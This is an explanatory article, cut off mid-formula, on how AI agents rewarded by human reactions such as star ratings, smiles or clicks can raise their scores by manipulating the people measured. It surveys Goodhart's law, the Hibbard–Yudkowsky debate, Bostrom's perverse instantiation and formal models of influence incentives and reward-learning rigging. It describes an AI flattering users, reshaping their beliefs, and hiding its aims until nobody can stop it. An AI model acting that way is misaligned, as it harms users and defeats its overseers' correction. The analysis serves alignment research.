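# How an AI agent can game measures of human reaction by influencing the people measured

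## Scoring an agent by the reactions of people it can influence

Developers often judge an AI system by how people respond to it. They count clicks, collect star ratings, and ask users whether they are satisfied, and some proposals would read happiness from faces. These responses are easy to record, while usefulness is hard to measure directly. But the system can influence the people whose responses make up its score, so it can raise the score by changing their responses, whether or not it does anything useful.

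Suppose an assistant answers questions for a company's customers. After each conversation, the customer gives it one to five stars, and the developer trains it to get as many stars as it can. In machine learning, the assistant is called an agent, a system that chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, which here means choosing a reply to each message. The reward function is the rule that assigns a score to what happens, in this case the number of stars. The developer wants customers to get correct and useful help, but nothing records whether they do. The developer therefore has the agent maximise the average star rating as a proxy utility, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the real goal. The measured reaction is the human response that the proxy utility records, here the customer's tap on the stars.

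Even in ordinary conversations, people can rate an unhelpful reply above a helpful one. Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers a cracked screen, and it does not. A reply that says so plainly may get two stars, while a warm and vaguely promising one may get five, because the customer rates the conversation before filing the claim. If training favours whatever gets more stars, the assistant drifts towards vague promises. This can happen without any intent to deceive; "gaming" here means only that a policy's score rises without the good that the score stood for. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the company began withdrawing it after three days.

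### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Critics later used the remark to criticize the Thatcher government, which tried to run monetary policy by setting targets for the money supply. The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 paper on education by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In an interview reported in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart called his law a throwaway line in a speech and said it was better known than his hundreds of academic articles.

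Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of banks that are required to hold 3% capital reserves under some exact definition. Accountants will rearrange balance sheets until they meet the definition, which makes the reserve figure a poorer guide to whether a bank is sound.

The same entry explains why a stronger optimiser makes the problem worse. Let $V$ be what people value and $U$ be the proxy. A search for the highest $U$ finds options where $V$ is high, but also options where $U$ overstates $V$, and a wider search finds more overstatement. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of \$2. The other five lose \$20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten probably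 belongs to a losing action, because one large overestimate is enough to rank it above the five good ones.

This tendency has exceptions. Arbital credits one to Scott Garrabrant. If the proxy $U$ and the goal $V$ are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest $U$ is still the best way to get a high $V$, even though $V$ will usually fall short of $U$. The entry leaves open exactly when optimising a proxy destroys the goal and when it only achieves less of the goal than the proxy suggests.

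An agent can cause errors in star ratings, whereas the errors in the ten estimates exist before it chooses, and it can only come across them by chance. A rating comes from a person, and the agent's actions are among the causes of that person's response. By talking to the customer, the assistant can create a gap between the rating and the help it gave. A weather service scored on the accuracy of its forecasts cannot do this, since it cannot change the weather. The developer cannot simply remove the agent's influence on the rating, because real help also raises the rating through that influence.

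### Four routes to a higher score

It helps to write the score out. Customer $i$ has a reaction $r_i$, which depends on what the assistant did for that customer, $o_i$, and on the customer's cognitive state, $c_i$. Cognitive state covers everything in a person that affects how they evaluate the agent: beliefs, tastes, moods, standards. An instrument $M$ turns the reaction into a recorded number, and the proxy utility is the average of those numbers over the group $P$ of people who give ratings:

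$$U = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} M(r_i), \qquad r_i = f(o_i, c_i).$$

The developer hopes that $U$ will increase only when $o_i$ gets better for the customers, but each part of the formula provides another way to raise $U$.

An agent can falsify the record of people's reactions, as a shop manager does when he fills in customer comment cards himself. This differs from influencing the people measured, because the customers' reactions don't change. A lock on the card box would prevent the falsification but wouldn't stop the manager from influencing customers.

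The agent can also produce the reaction without the benefit that the reaction used to indicate. A garage that washes and vacuums a car but leaves the worn brake pads in place pleases the customer. The customer still judges garages the same way, but the garage has exploited a blind spot in that judgement, since few people inspect brake pads as readily as they notice clean seats. The vague reply about the warranty is another example.

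An agent can also change the person's tastes, beliefs or standards, so that the same service gets a better response. A snack maker that adds a little more salt each year may end up with customers who find its rivals bland. A landlord who persuades tenants that damp walls are normal in old buildings gets fewer complaints. In these cases the responses are sincere, so asking again more carefully would get the same answers.

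Finally, the agent can change who is measured. If a gym makes members who complain uncomfortable enough to leave, and then surveys the rest, it will report rising satisfaction even though no member is happier.

Real cases mix these forms of influence. A lie that wins approval today also leaves a false belief that affects later ratings. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. The misleading warranty reply would score badly if the company asked for the rating a month later, after the insurer or manufacturer had turned down the claim, but the same delay would not fix the rating of a tenant who now expects damp.

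Influence of this sort can be legitimate. By the end of the year, a good music teacher's pupils hear faults that they would have missed at the start, and they may value a demanding hour of scales that they would once have rated poorly. The teacher has changed their cognitive state, and her ratings may rise because of it. In the formula, she and the landlord both alter $c_i$ and raise $U$. Distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influence therefore requires something besides a score built only from reactions.

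### The argument about smiles

Much of the early discussion of this problem in AI concerned a proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a magazine column by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard wanted to make very capable machines benevolent. He distrusted fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines values instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as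 values.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. He warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, an extreme version of the gym's method. He also worried that a machine built to enjoy human company might force itself on people, and suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it. That change stops the machine from imposing itself, but it also adds a new measured reaction to the score, which a machine could raise by making people dependent on it.

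Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a euphoria-inducing drug would satisfy the target, as would enormous numbers of tiny manufactured mannequins with happy faces. He argued that the design would seem to work as long as the AI lacked the physical means to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this described a crude stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and would come to associate happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He gave himself as an example, writing that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and that it never occurred to him to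 drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This argument is partly right, because foresight does rule out shortcuts that backfire, such as a drug that eventually leaves its users visibly miserable. But a model of the world only predicts the consequences of each action, and the reward function determines which ones count. If the reward depends on people's expressions, an agent with better foresight will get the rewarded expressions more reliably. Hibbard's own example is weaker than it looks, because he presumably cares about his wife herself as well as the sound she makes.

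The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy would be too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

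Yudkowsky (2006), in an answer under the same subject line, objected to the word "fooled" because it compares the AI's behaviour with what the programmers had in mind, and the AI has only its code. Two years later, his *Magical Categories* developed this point by separating discrimination from classification. Any program that compares two images can detect that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile. But the training examples don't settle whether the smiley counts as a "smile" for the purposes of the reward, because nobody had molecular smileys to label during training, and many different concepts fit the same labelled photographs. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he could not trace to a source, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs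 with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones.

That argument concerns how learned concepts generalise, and better training data could in principle weaken it. *Magical Categories* ends with a different argument, which better data would not weaken. Suppose the AI learns exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile and classifies every borderline case as he would. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it is strong enough to produce smiles by other means, it fixes faces into permanent smiles and starts copying them. The AI recognises smiles correctly throughout, but smiling no longer indicates happiness.

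Hibbard thought his critic, Yudkowsky, should have addressed his revised design from 2004. In that design, one set of learning processes would keep updating its recognition of humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognised. Another set would learn behaviour, with happiness so defined as the reward. Hibbard had a good reason for the continual updating, since the world changes, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence", and a frozen detector would go out of date. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "yes, that's happiness" about hydrogen atoms. The problem is that agreement is another reaction the agent can influence, and in the revised design the learning process even determines who counts as a person whose agreement matters.

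Both sides could accept that smiles are evidence of happiness. According to Arbital, an AI that made people truly happy would increase the number of smiles, so smiles are a fair sign that things are going well. But those smiles might be only about $10^{-30}$ of the number that an AI could produce by aiming at smiles directly, and the molecular smileys it would make to reach that maximum would contain no happiness.

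Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known account of this problem, which it calls "perverse instantiation": the AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that its designers would hate. In a summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. If it is forbidden to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each change to the instructions blocks one way of causing the reaction, but the agent can look for another. Bostrom also responded to Hibbard's objection. The AI may understand what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, so it would use that understanding mainly to keep up appearances until nobody can stop it.

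The IEET summary is more guarded than Bostrom about how much these scenarios prove. It notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the scenarios assume a particular style of AI that nobody has to build, and it expresses uncertainty about how to weigh such remote possibilities. That caution is fair for the scenarios involving nanotechnology and brain surgery, but the underlying argument requires only that the agent have an easier way to get the reaction than the one its designers had in mind. The assistant with the star ratings has an easier way if it can write soothing sentences.

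In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) quotes his 2001 proposal and concedes that it might cause AI agents "to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". He also cites a 2005 observation by Marcus Hutter about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Hutter noted that any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans might increase that reward by manipulating or threatening them. Hutter's is the early version of the problem closest to the customer assistant, since manipulation and threats require only conversation.

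## Why influencing people becomes the best strategy

Influencing people takes effort that an agent could spend on helping them, so an agent that maximises a score has to divide its effort between the two. The following invented example shows one way it might do so, using functions chosen only to keep the algebra short.

An assistant spends a share $x$ of its effort on serving people and the rest, $1-x$, on influencing how they react. The true value of its service is $V=\sqrt{x}$, so each extra bit of effort helps, but less than the one before. The measured score adds the reactions that the assistant gains by influence, where $k$ is its skill at influencing people:

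$$U=\sqrt{x}+k\sqrt{1-x}.$$

Training for the score moves effort from one use to the other until a further shift would no longer raise $U$. That happens where $\sqrt{1-x}=k\sqrt{x}$, which gives

$$x=\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

| Skill at influence $k$ | Share of effort on service $x$ | Measured score $U$ | True value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
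| 3 | 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

At each of these optima, the true value is one divided by the score, so an assistant with twice the score is half as useful. A developer who chose among the four assistants by rating would pick the worst one.

Some of this depends on the square roots. They rise most steeply near zero, so shifting a little effort from service to influence adds a good deal to the score and barely reduces service. Even an assistant with $k=0.1$ puts about 1% of its effort into influence, though true value then falls by only half a percent. If the score rose linearly with both kinds of effort, with $U=x+k(1-x)$, the assistant would not influence anyone until $k$ passed 1, and after that it would do nothing else. With other functions too, the agent turns to influence when the next bit of effort would raise the score more there than in service.

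A more capable assistant may also be better at serving people. Suppose service is worth $m\sqrt{x}$, where $m$ is the assistant's skill at service and $x$ is the share of effort it spends on service. The best share is then $m^2/(m^2+k^2)$, so if both skills double, the assistant divides its effort as before and its true value doubles. Starting from $m=k=1$, an assistant whose skill at service doubles ends up less useful only if its skill at influence grows more than fivefold. In this example, greater capability does harm only when skill at influence outgrows skill at service by enough.

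### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates one of these, the regressional variant, with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height and skill correlate imperfectly, so the tallest candidates tend to be less skilled than their height suggests. The same problem affects the earlier example of ten actions with noisy estimates. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes"). An agent that knows how noisy its estimates are can discount the extreme ones.

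In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. An assistant might find replies unlike any customers have rated before, for which star ratings no longer match how helpful they are. This is harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply as a system gets stronger.

The causal variant arises when a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer, may learn to reward length. Selecting answers with high scores from the model then produces longer answers that are no better.

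*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the last variant, the adversarial one, as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. When an agent influences the people whose reactions determine its score, the agent is the adversary.

All four variants can occur in an assistant scored by star ratings. The effort-splitting example contains no noise, so the regressional variant is absent. The causal variant is present because influence raises the score without improving the help. The adversarial variant is present because the agent picks its actions for their effect on the score. The extremal variant appears when a developer extrapolates from weak agents to strong ones. When $k$ is near zero, the score and the true value almost coincide, so a developer who tested only such assistants would have no warning of what happens at $k=3$.

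Measurements of over-optimisation may not cover policies that actively manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its results probably leave out such policies, because the models it tested in 2022 were too weak for such strategies. It adds that its scaling laws may break down once models can carry them out.

The amount of harm also depends on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, with long tails favouring harm. This fits Garrabrant's exception for jointly normal variables, whose tails are thin. But a developer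 who estimates the distribution from past ratings learns about the gaps that the old policy produced. An agent that finds a new way to influence people changes the distribution, possibly including its tail.

More data does not help, for the same reason. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of their average is 0.1 with 100 ratings and 0.01 with 10,000. At $k=2$ the average converges on 2.24, while the true value of the service is 0.45. The gap of 1.79 stays the same at every sample size because the agent has shifted the average itself. A Bayesian correction would work if the developer knew how much of the score came from influence, but a correction estimated while the agent did little influencing will be too small once the agent does more. Extra conversations may even widen the gap, since each one gives the agent another chance to learn what influences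 people. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether the customer's warranty claim was valid.

### When a proxy leaves things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when it is harmful to optimise a goal that omits something people care about. In their model the world has $L$ attributes, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, each with a lower bound. A person's true utility $V(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where the cost $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute. The designer gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

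Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

The paper gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement, so the proxy score depends on those two alone. In the paper's run, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A hand calculation gives an idea of the size of the loss. If all four attributes start at 5, true utility is 20. If none can drop below zero, the proxy score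 is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero, which reduces true utility to 14.14.

The main theorem shows when optimising an incomplete proxy of this kind must eventually do arbitrarily large harm. The condition is that, for every level $u$, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $V(s)\ge u$ is compact. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$. When this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves true utility at or below $u$, however low $u$ is, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Without compactness, this guarantee fails. The theorem applies whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

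Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns guarantee compactness, given some further assumptions. As each attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it must never increase and must tend to zero. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the marginal cost of every attribute must stay above some positive number.

In the forthcoming article *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth considers a world with two good features, say happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x+y$, neither feature can be negative, and resources require $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Maximising happiness alone leads to about $(4.25,\,0)$. True utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at $(3,3)$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at $(2,2)$. Compactness holds in both cases,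 so it doesn't guarantee that optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than before. Compactness is also too demanding, because it rules out any true utility with a lower bound, and proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every possible state with the highest true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with the first result above, it implies that maximising the proxy misses the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state where this feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. It implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. One of Neth's examples is a department that maximises its publication count. If its papers have some significance now,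 and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance, the department eventually ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

Both conditions hold for the assistant that splits its effort, but their consequences only partly follow. The rating is the feature that the proxy tracks, and the value of the service, $V$, is the omitted one. Minimal Balance holds because the best state has $V=1$, above the minimum of zero. Actual Balance holds whenever the assistant starts by giving any service at all, because no service is worse than some. But at $k=2$ true value ends at 0.45, not at zero as the first result implies. The model assumes that cutting an omitted attribute always makes room for a higher score. Here that stops being true because real help also earns stars, which an assistant that neglected service altogether would lose.

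Whether maximising the rating makes things worse again depends on the starting point. With $k=1$, an assistant that begins with all its effort on service drops from a true value of 1 to 0.71. One that begins with only a tenth of its effort on service rises from 0.32 to the same 0.71, although Actual Balance held at the start. For any $k$ above zero, maximising the rating produces less true value than the assistant could achieve, as Minimal Balance would suggest. Neth also notes that the results concern the long run and do not establish how quickly the damage occurs.

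### The path through the person

The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has one utility function throughout, and the robot can change only the state of the world. A causal influence diagram can represent an agent that also changes the person. It is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some nodes stand for the agent's actions, some for its utility, and the others for whatever else matters. For the assistant with star ratings it looks like this:

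```
            +--> service ----------+
            |                      |
action -----+                      +--> reaction --> score
            |                      |
            +--> cognitive state --+
```

The developer intended the upper route, and the lower one is influence on the customer. A fuller diagram would also have an arrow from service to cognitive state, because people who get good service can come to expect more.

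Researchers use such diagrams to define what an agent has reason to control. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate a definition that Everitt and colleagues published in 2021. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_a}\mid \mathrm{pa}\right]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U\mid \mathrm{pa}\right].$$

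Here $\mathrm{pa}$ is what the agent observes before acting, and $U_{X_a}$ is the score that would result if $X$ took the value it would have had under another action $a$, while the agent's real action still affected the score by every other route. With $k=2$, the assistant puts a fifth of its effort into service. If its customers received the same service but stayed in the cognitive state they would have been in without any influence, the score would fall from 2.24 to 0.45. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive over its customers' cognitive state. With $k=0$, the score would not change, so there would be no such incentive.

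The graph alone can also show whether an instrumental control incentive is possible. In a diagram with a single decision, an incentive over $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path leads from the action through $X$ to the utility. Whether the incentive is actually present depends on the strength of the effects. The assistant's diagram has such a path through the customer's cognitive state, but the diagram for the weather service mentioned earlier has none through the weather.

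The test doesn't show whether an incentive is bad. The assistant also has an incentive to influence the quality of its service, and the developer wants it to have one. Other incentives are unwelcome. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a recommender system can perform well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their existing tastes. A system could drift into this merely because predictable users click more reliably on what it shows them.

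### People who change over time

A model of a single decision misses much of the benefit an agent gets from influencing someone, because a change in that person's tastes keeps affecting their reactions long afterwards. The usual model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores the step. The reward function never changes, so the model has no natural way to represent a person who judges the same event differently in January and in June.

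*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up sincerely content with her unhealthy habits, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

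To describe such cases they define a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, as a tuple

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ allows the agent's action to change both the world and the person. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, which describes how a person in that state evaluates the step. The person can also evaluate steps that happen while they are in a different cognitive state, so the model can represent someone who objects now to being manipulated next year, even though they will be happy with it then.

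An agent in a DR-MDP still needs a single number to maximise. One candidate, among eight that Carroll and colleagues compare, is real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps included in the sum. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over a series of visits is in effect maximising this sum, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

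Whether an agent influences someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues imagine an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, that does nothing at every step. The inaction baseline is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta$, that the person could go through under this policy. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ for it produces a different distribution: $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi^*)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$.

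An influence incentive is a broader concept than an instrumental control incentive. Suppose that an objective rewards an agent only for acting at random, and that random actions change people's tastes. The agent has no control incentive over those tastes, because they don't affect its reward. But every optimal policy changes them as a side effect, so there is an influence incentive. The definition also covers welcome influence, such as that of a good teacher. Its weak point in practice is that it depends on what counts as inaction. A recommender has to show something, so in one example Carroll and colleagues choose a default to stand for inaction, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

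### How long it takes for influence to pay

In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or keeps him there. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at $-100$ and inaction at $+10$. Once influenced, he scores being shown them at $+100$ and inaction at $-100$. The scores for inaction come from an appendix, which gives them for a mathematically identical example about a personal trainer.

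Under real-time reward, a system that never influences Bob gets a total of $10H$ over $H$ steps. A system that influences him at every step loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of $100H-200$.

| Horizon $H$ | Never influence | Influence at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence yields more total reward when the horizon is three steps or longer. The best policy is then to start at once, because waiting would replace a later reward of 100 with one of 10. The paper's main text gives the same threshold, a horizon greater than 2. One of its appendix tables lists influence as optimal at every horizon in this example, which cannot be right with these payoffs.

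Bob's scores show what a system trained on real-time reward would do, but they do not establish that he is better off. Someone committed to adding up satisfaction might argue that the system does Bob a favour if he really gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes rewards from different moments can be added, and that the scores of Bob's two selves are on a common scale. It would not help if Bob objected more strongly in his natural state as the horizon grew, because the influenced Bob could raise his scores in return, and the two could keep doing this without end.

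A theorem extends the example to a wider class of cases. Let there be two cognitive states, natural ($\theta_N$) and influenced ($\theta_I$), and suppose that the world and the person change deterministically. The process starts in state $s_0$ with the person in $\theta_N$. Only a particular action, taken in a state that the agent can reach, moves the person to $\theta_I$, and nothing moves them back. Let $s'$ be the state of the world immediately after that action, and let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns over an endless future starting from $s$ and $\theta$. Write $\Pi_N$ for the policies that never influence the person. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues then states that if a finite process of this kind has some policy $\pi$ for which

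$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_I)-\max_{\pi_N\in\Pi_N}\bar r(\pi_N,s_0,\theta_N)>\epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ a positive number, real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently large horizon $H$.

In words, if a changed person can keep giving a higher average reward than the agent could ever get from them unchanged, then over a long enough horizon every best policy changes them. The agent gives up reward once to influence the person, while the advantage of at least $\epsilon$ per step keeps adding up and eventually exceeds any finite initial loss, though a smaller advantage takes longer. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone, but the same reasoning applies. His averages are 100 when influenced and 10 when not, so the gap of 90 per step makes up for the initial loss almost immediately.

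The advantage of influence must also last. In another of the paper's examples, setting up influence takes two steps that reduce the agent's reward, and the reward from influence then shrinks by one point at every step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Shortening the horizon is an imperfect remedy, because some influence is rewarded even at a horizon of one step. Clickbait, for example, wins a click now and loses the site its readers' trust later.

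These results are theoretical. Carroll and colleagues chose the payoffs as plausible answers people might give, and they describe the examples as proofs that the failures can exist. They also assume that everyone's reward functions are known, as is how those functions change. The theorem gives a condition under which influence is advantageous, but only evidence about real users could show how often a real system meets it.

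### Rewarding improvement instead

A developer might try to avoid these incentives by rewarding an agent for how much people improve, so that it gets no credit for users who were already content. But an agent can game this measure too. Suppose a well-being app asks its users every week to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Before installing it, Carla would answer 6. An honest version of the app helps her reach 7. Another version spends the first week making her doubt herself, until she answers 3, and then builds her up to 7.

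If the app earns a point for every point of increase and loses nothing for a decrease, the honest version earns 1 and the manipulative version earns 4. The manipulative version could earn another 4 points each time it moved Carla from 7 down to 3 and back, although she would end each round where she began. The developer makes the same mistake of ignoring the decrease by taking the first reading at the end of the first week. The app has already lowered her starting point to 3 by then, so the measured improvement is $7-3=4$.

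The remedy is to take the first reading, $r_0$, before the app has any contact with Carla, and to count decreases as well as increases. The changes over $T$ weeks then cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-r_{t-1})=r_T-r_0.$$

The manipulative version now loses 3 points in the first week and gains 4 later, for a net gain of 1, the same as the honest version. Lowering the starting point no longer gives it an advantage, because $r_0$ was recorded before the app could affect it.

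The changes cancel only if they all carry the same weight. If each week's changes count for only 90% as much as the previous week's, an app can raise Carla's answer by 3 points one week, let it fall by 3 the next, and still keep $3-2.7=0.3$ points. The decrease must also happen within the measured period, and users who quit during a bad week must stay in the calculation. Even when these conditions hold, the score depends on the last reading, $r_T$. An app that flatters Carla into answering 9 earns 3 points, whether or not her life has improved.

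## Agents that can steer what they learn about human goals

Developers who cannot write a good reward function can have the agent learn what people want from the people themselves. They often do this when each fix to a hand-written reward function leaves the agent another loophole. A person who watches the agent can correct the reward function whenever a new loophole appears. But the agent can influence that person too, and so influence the correction.

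The danger is greatest when the agent learns its goal while pursuing it. If a developer collects all the answers before training the agent, the agent can't affect them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal and pursues it in a single run. People's answers determine what counts as success for this agent, and its actions affect those answers, so the answers become a target of optimisation, just as star ratings do.

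A small change to a system can create the problem. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting entitled users to the secret part of an internet forum. Users prove they are entitled by giving a password. If the bot can also write to users to ask for the password, Armstrong and colleagues point out, it has a motive to reveal the password while nominally asking for it, because correct answers lead to reward. An earlier paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), traced such manipulation to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones.

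### A learning process as a table of probabilities

In the 2020 model, the agent takes an action $a_i$ and then receives an observation $o_i$ on each of $n$ turns. The record of the first $m$ turns, $h_m=a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m$, is called a history, and it is complete when $m=n$. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the agent's latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior $\xi$, which assigns a probability to each possible environment.

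A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ that each candidate reward function is the right one after a complete history $h_n$. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include an agent that infers carefully from evidence, but also one that writes a wish on the ground and then adopts whatever it finds written there.

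The value of a policy $\pi$ is the reward that the agent expects under the goal it ends up with:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n).$$

The history $h_n$ determines both how well the agent did under a reward function, $R(h_n)$, and how probable that reward function is, $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$. The agent can therefore raise $V$ by doing better at a goal or by learning an easier one.

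A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every $R$ and $h_n$

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The agent's actions may help it discover which environment it is in, but they cannot change which goal is right there.

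Unriggability is a weaker condition, which concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average of the candidate reward functions after a complete history, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expected average

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

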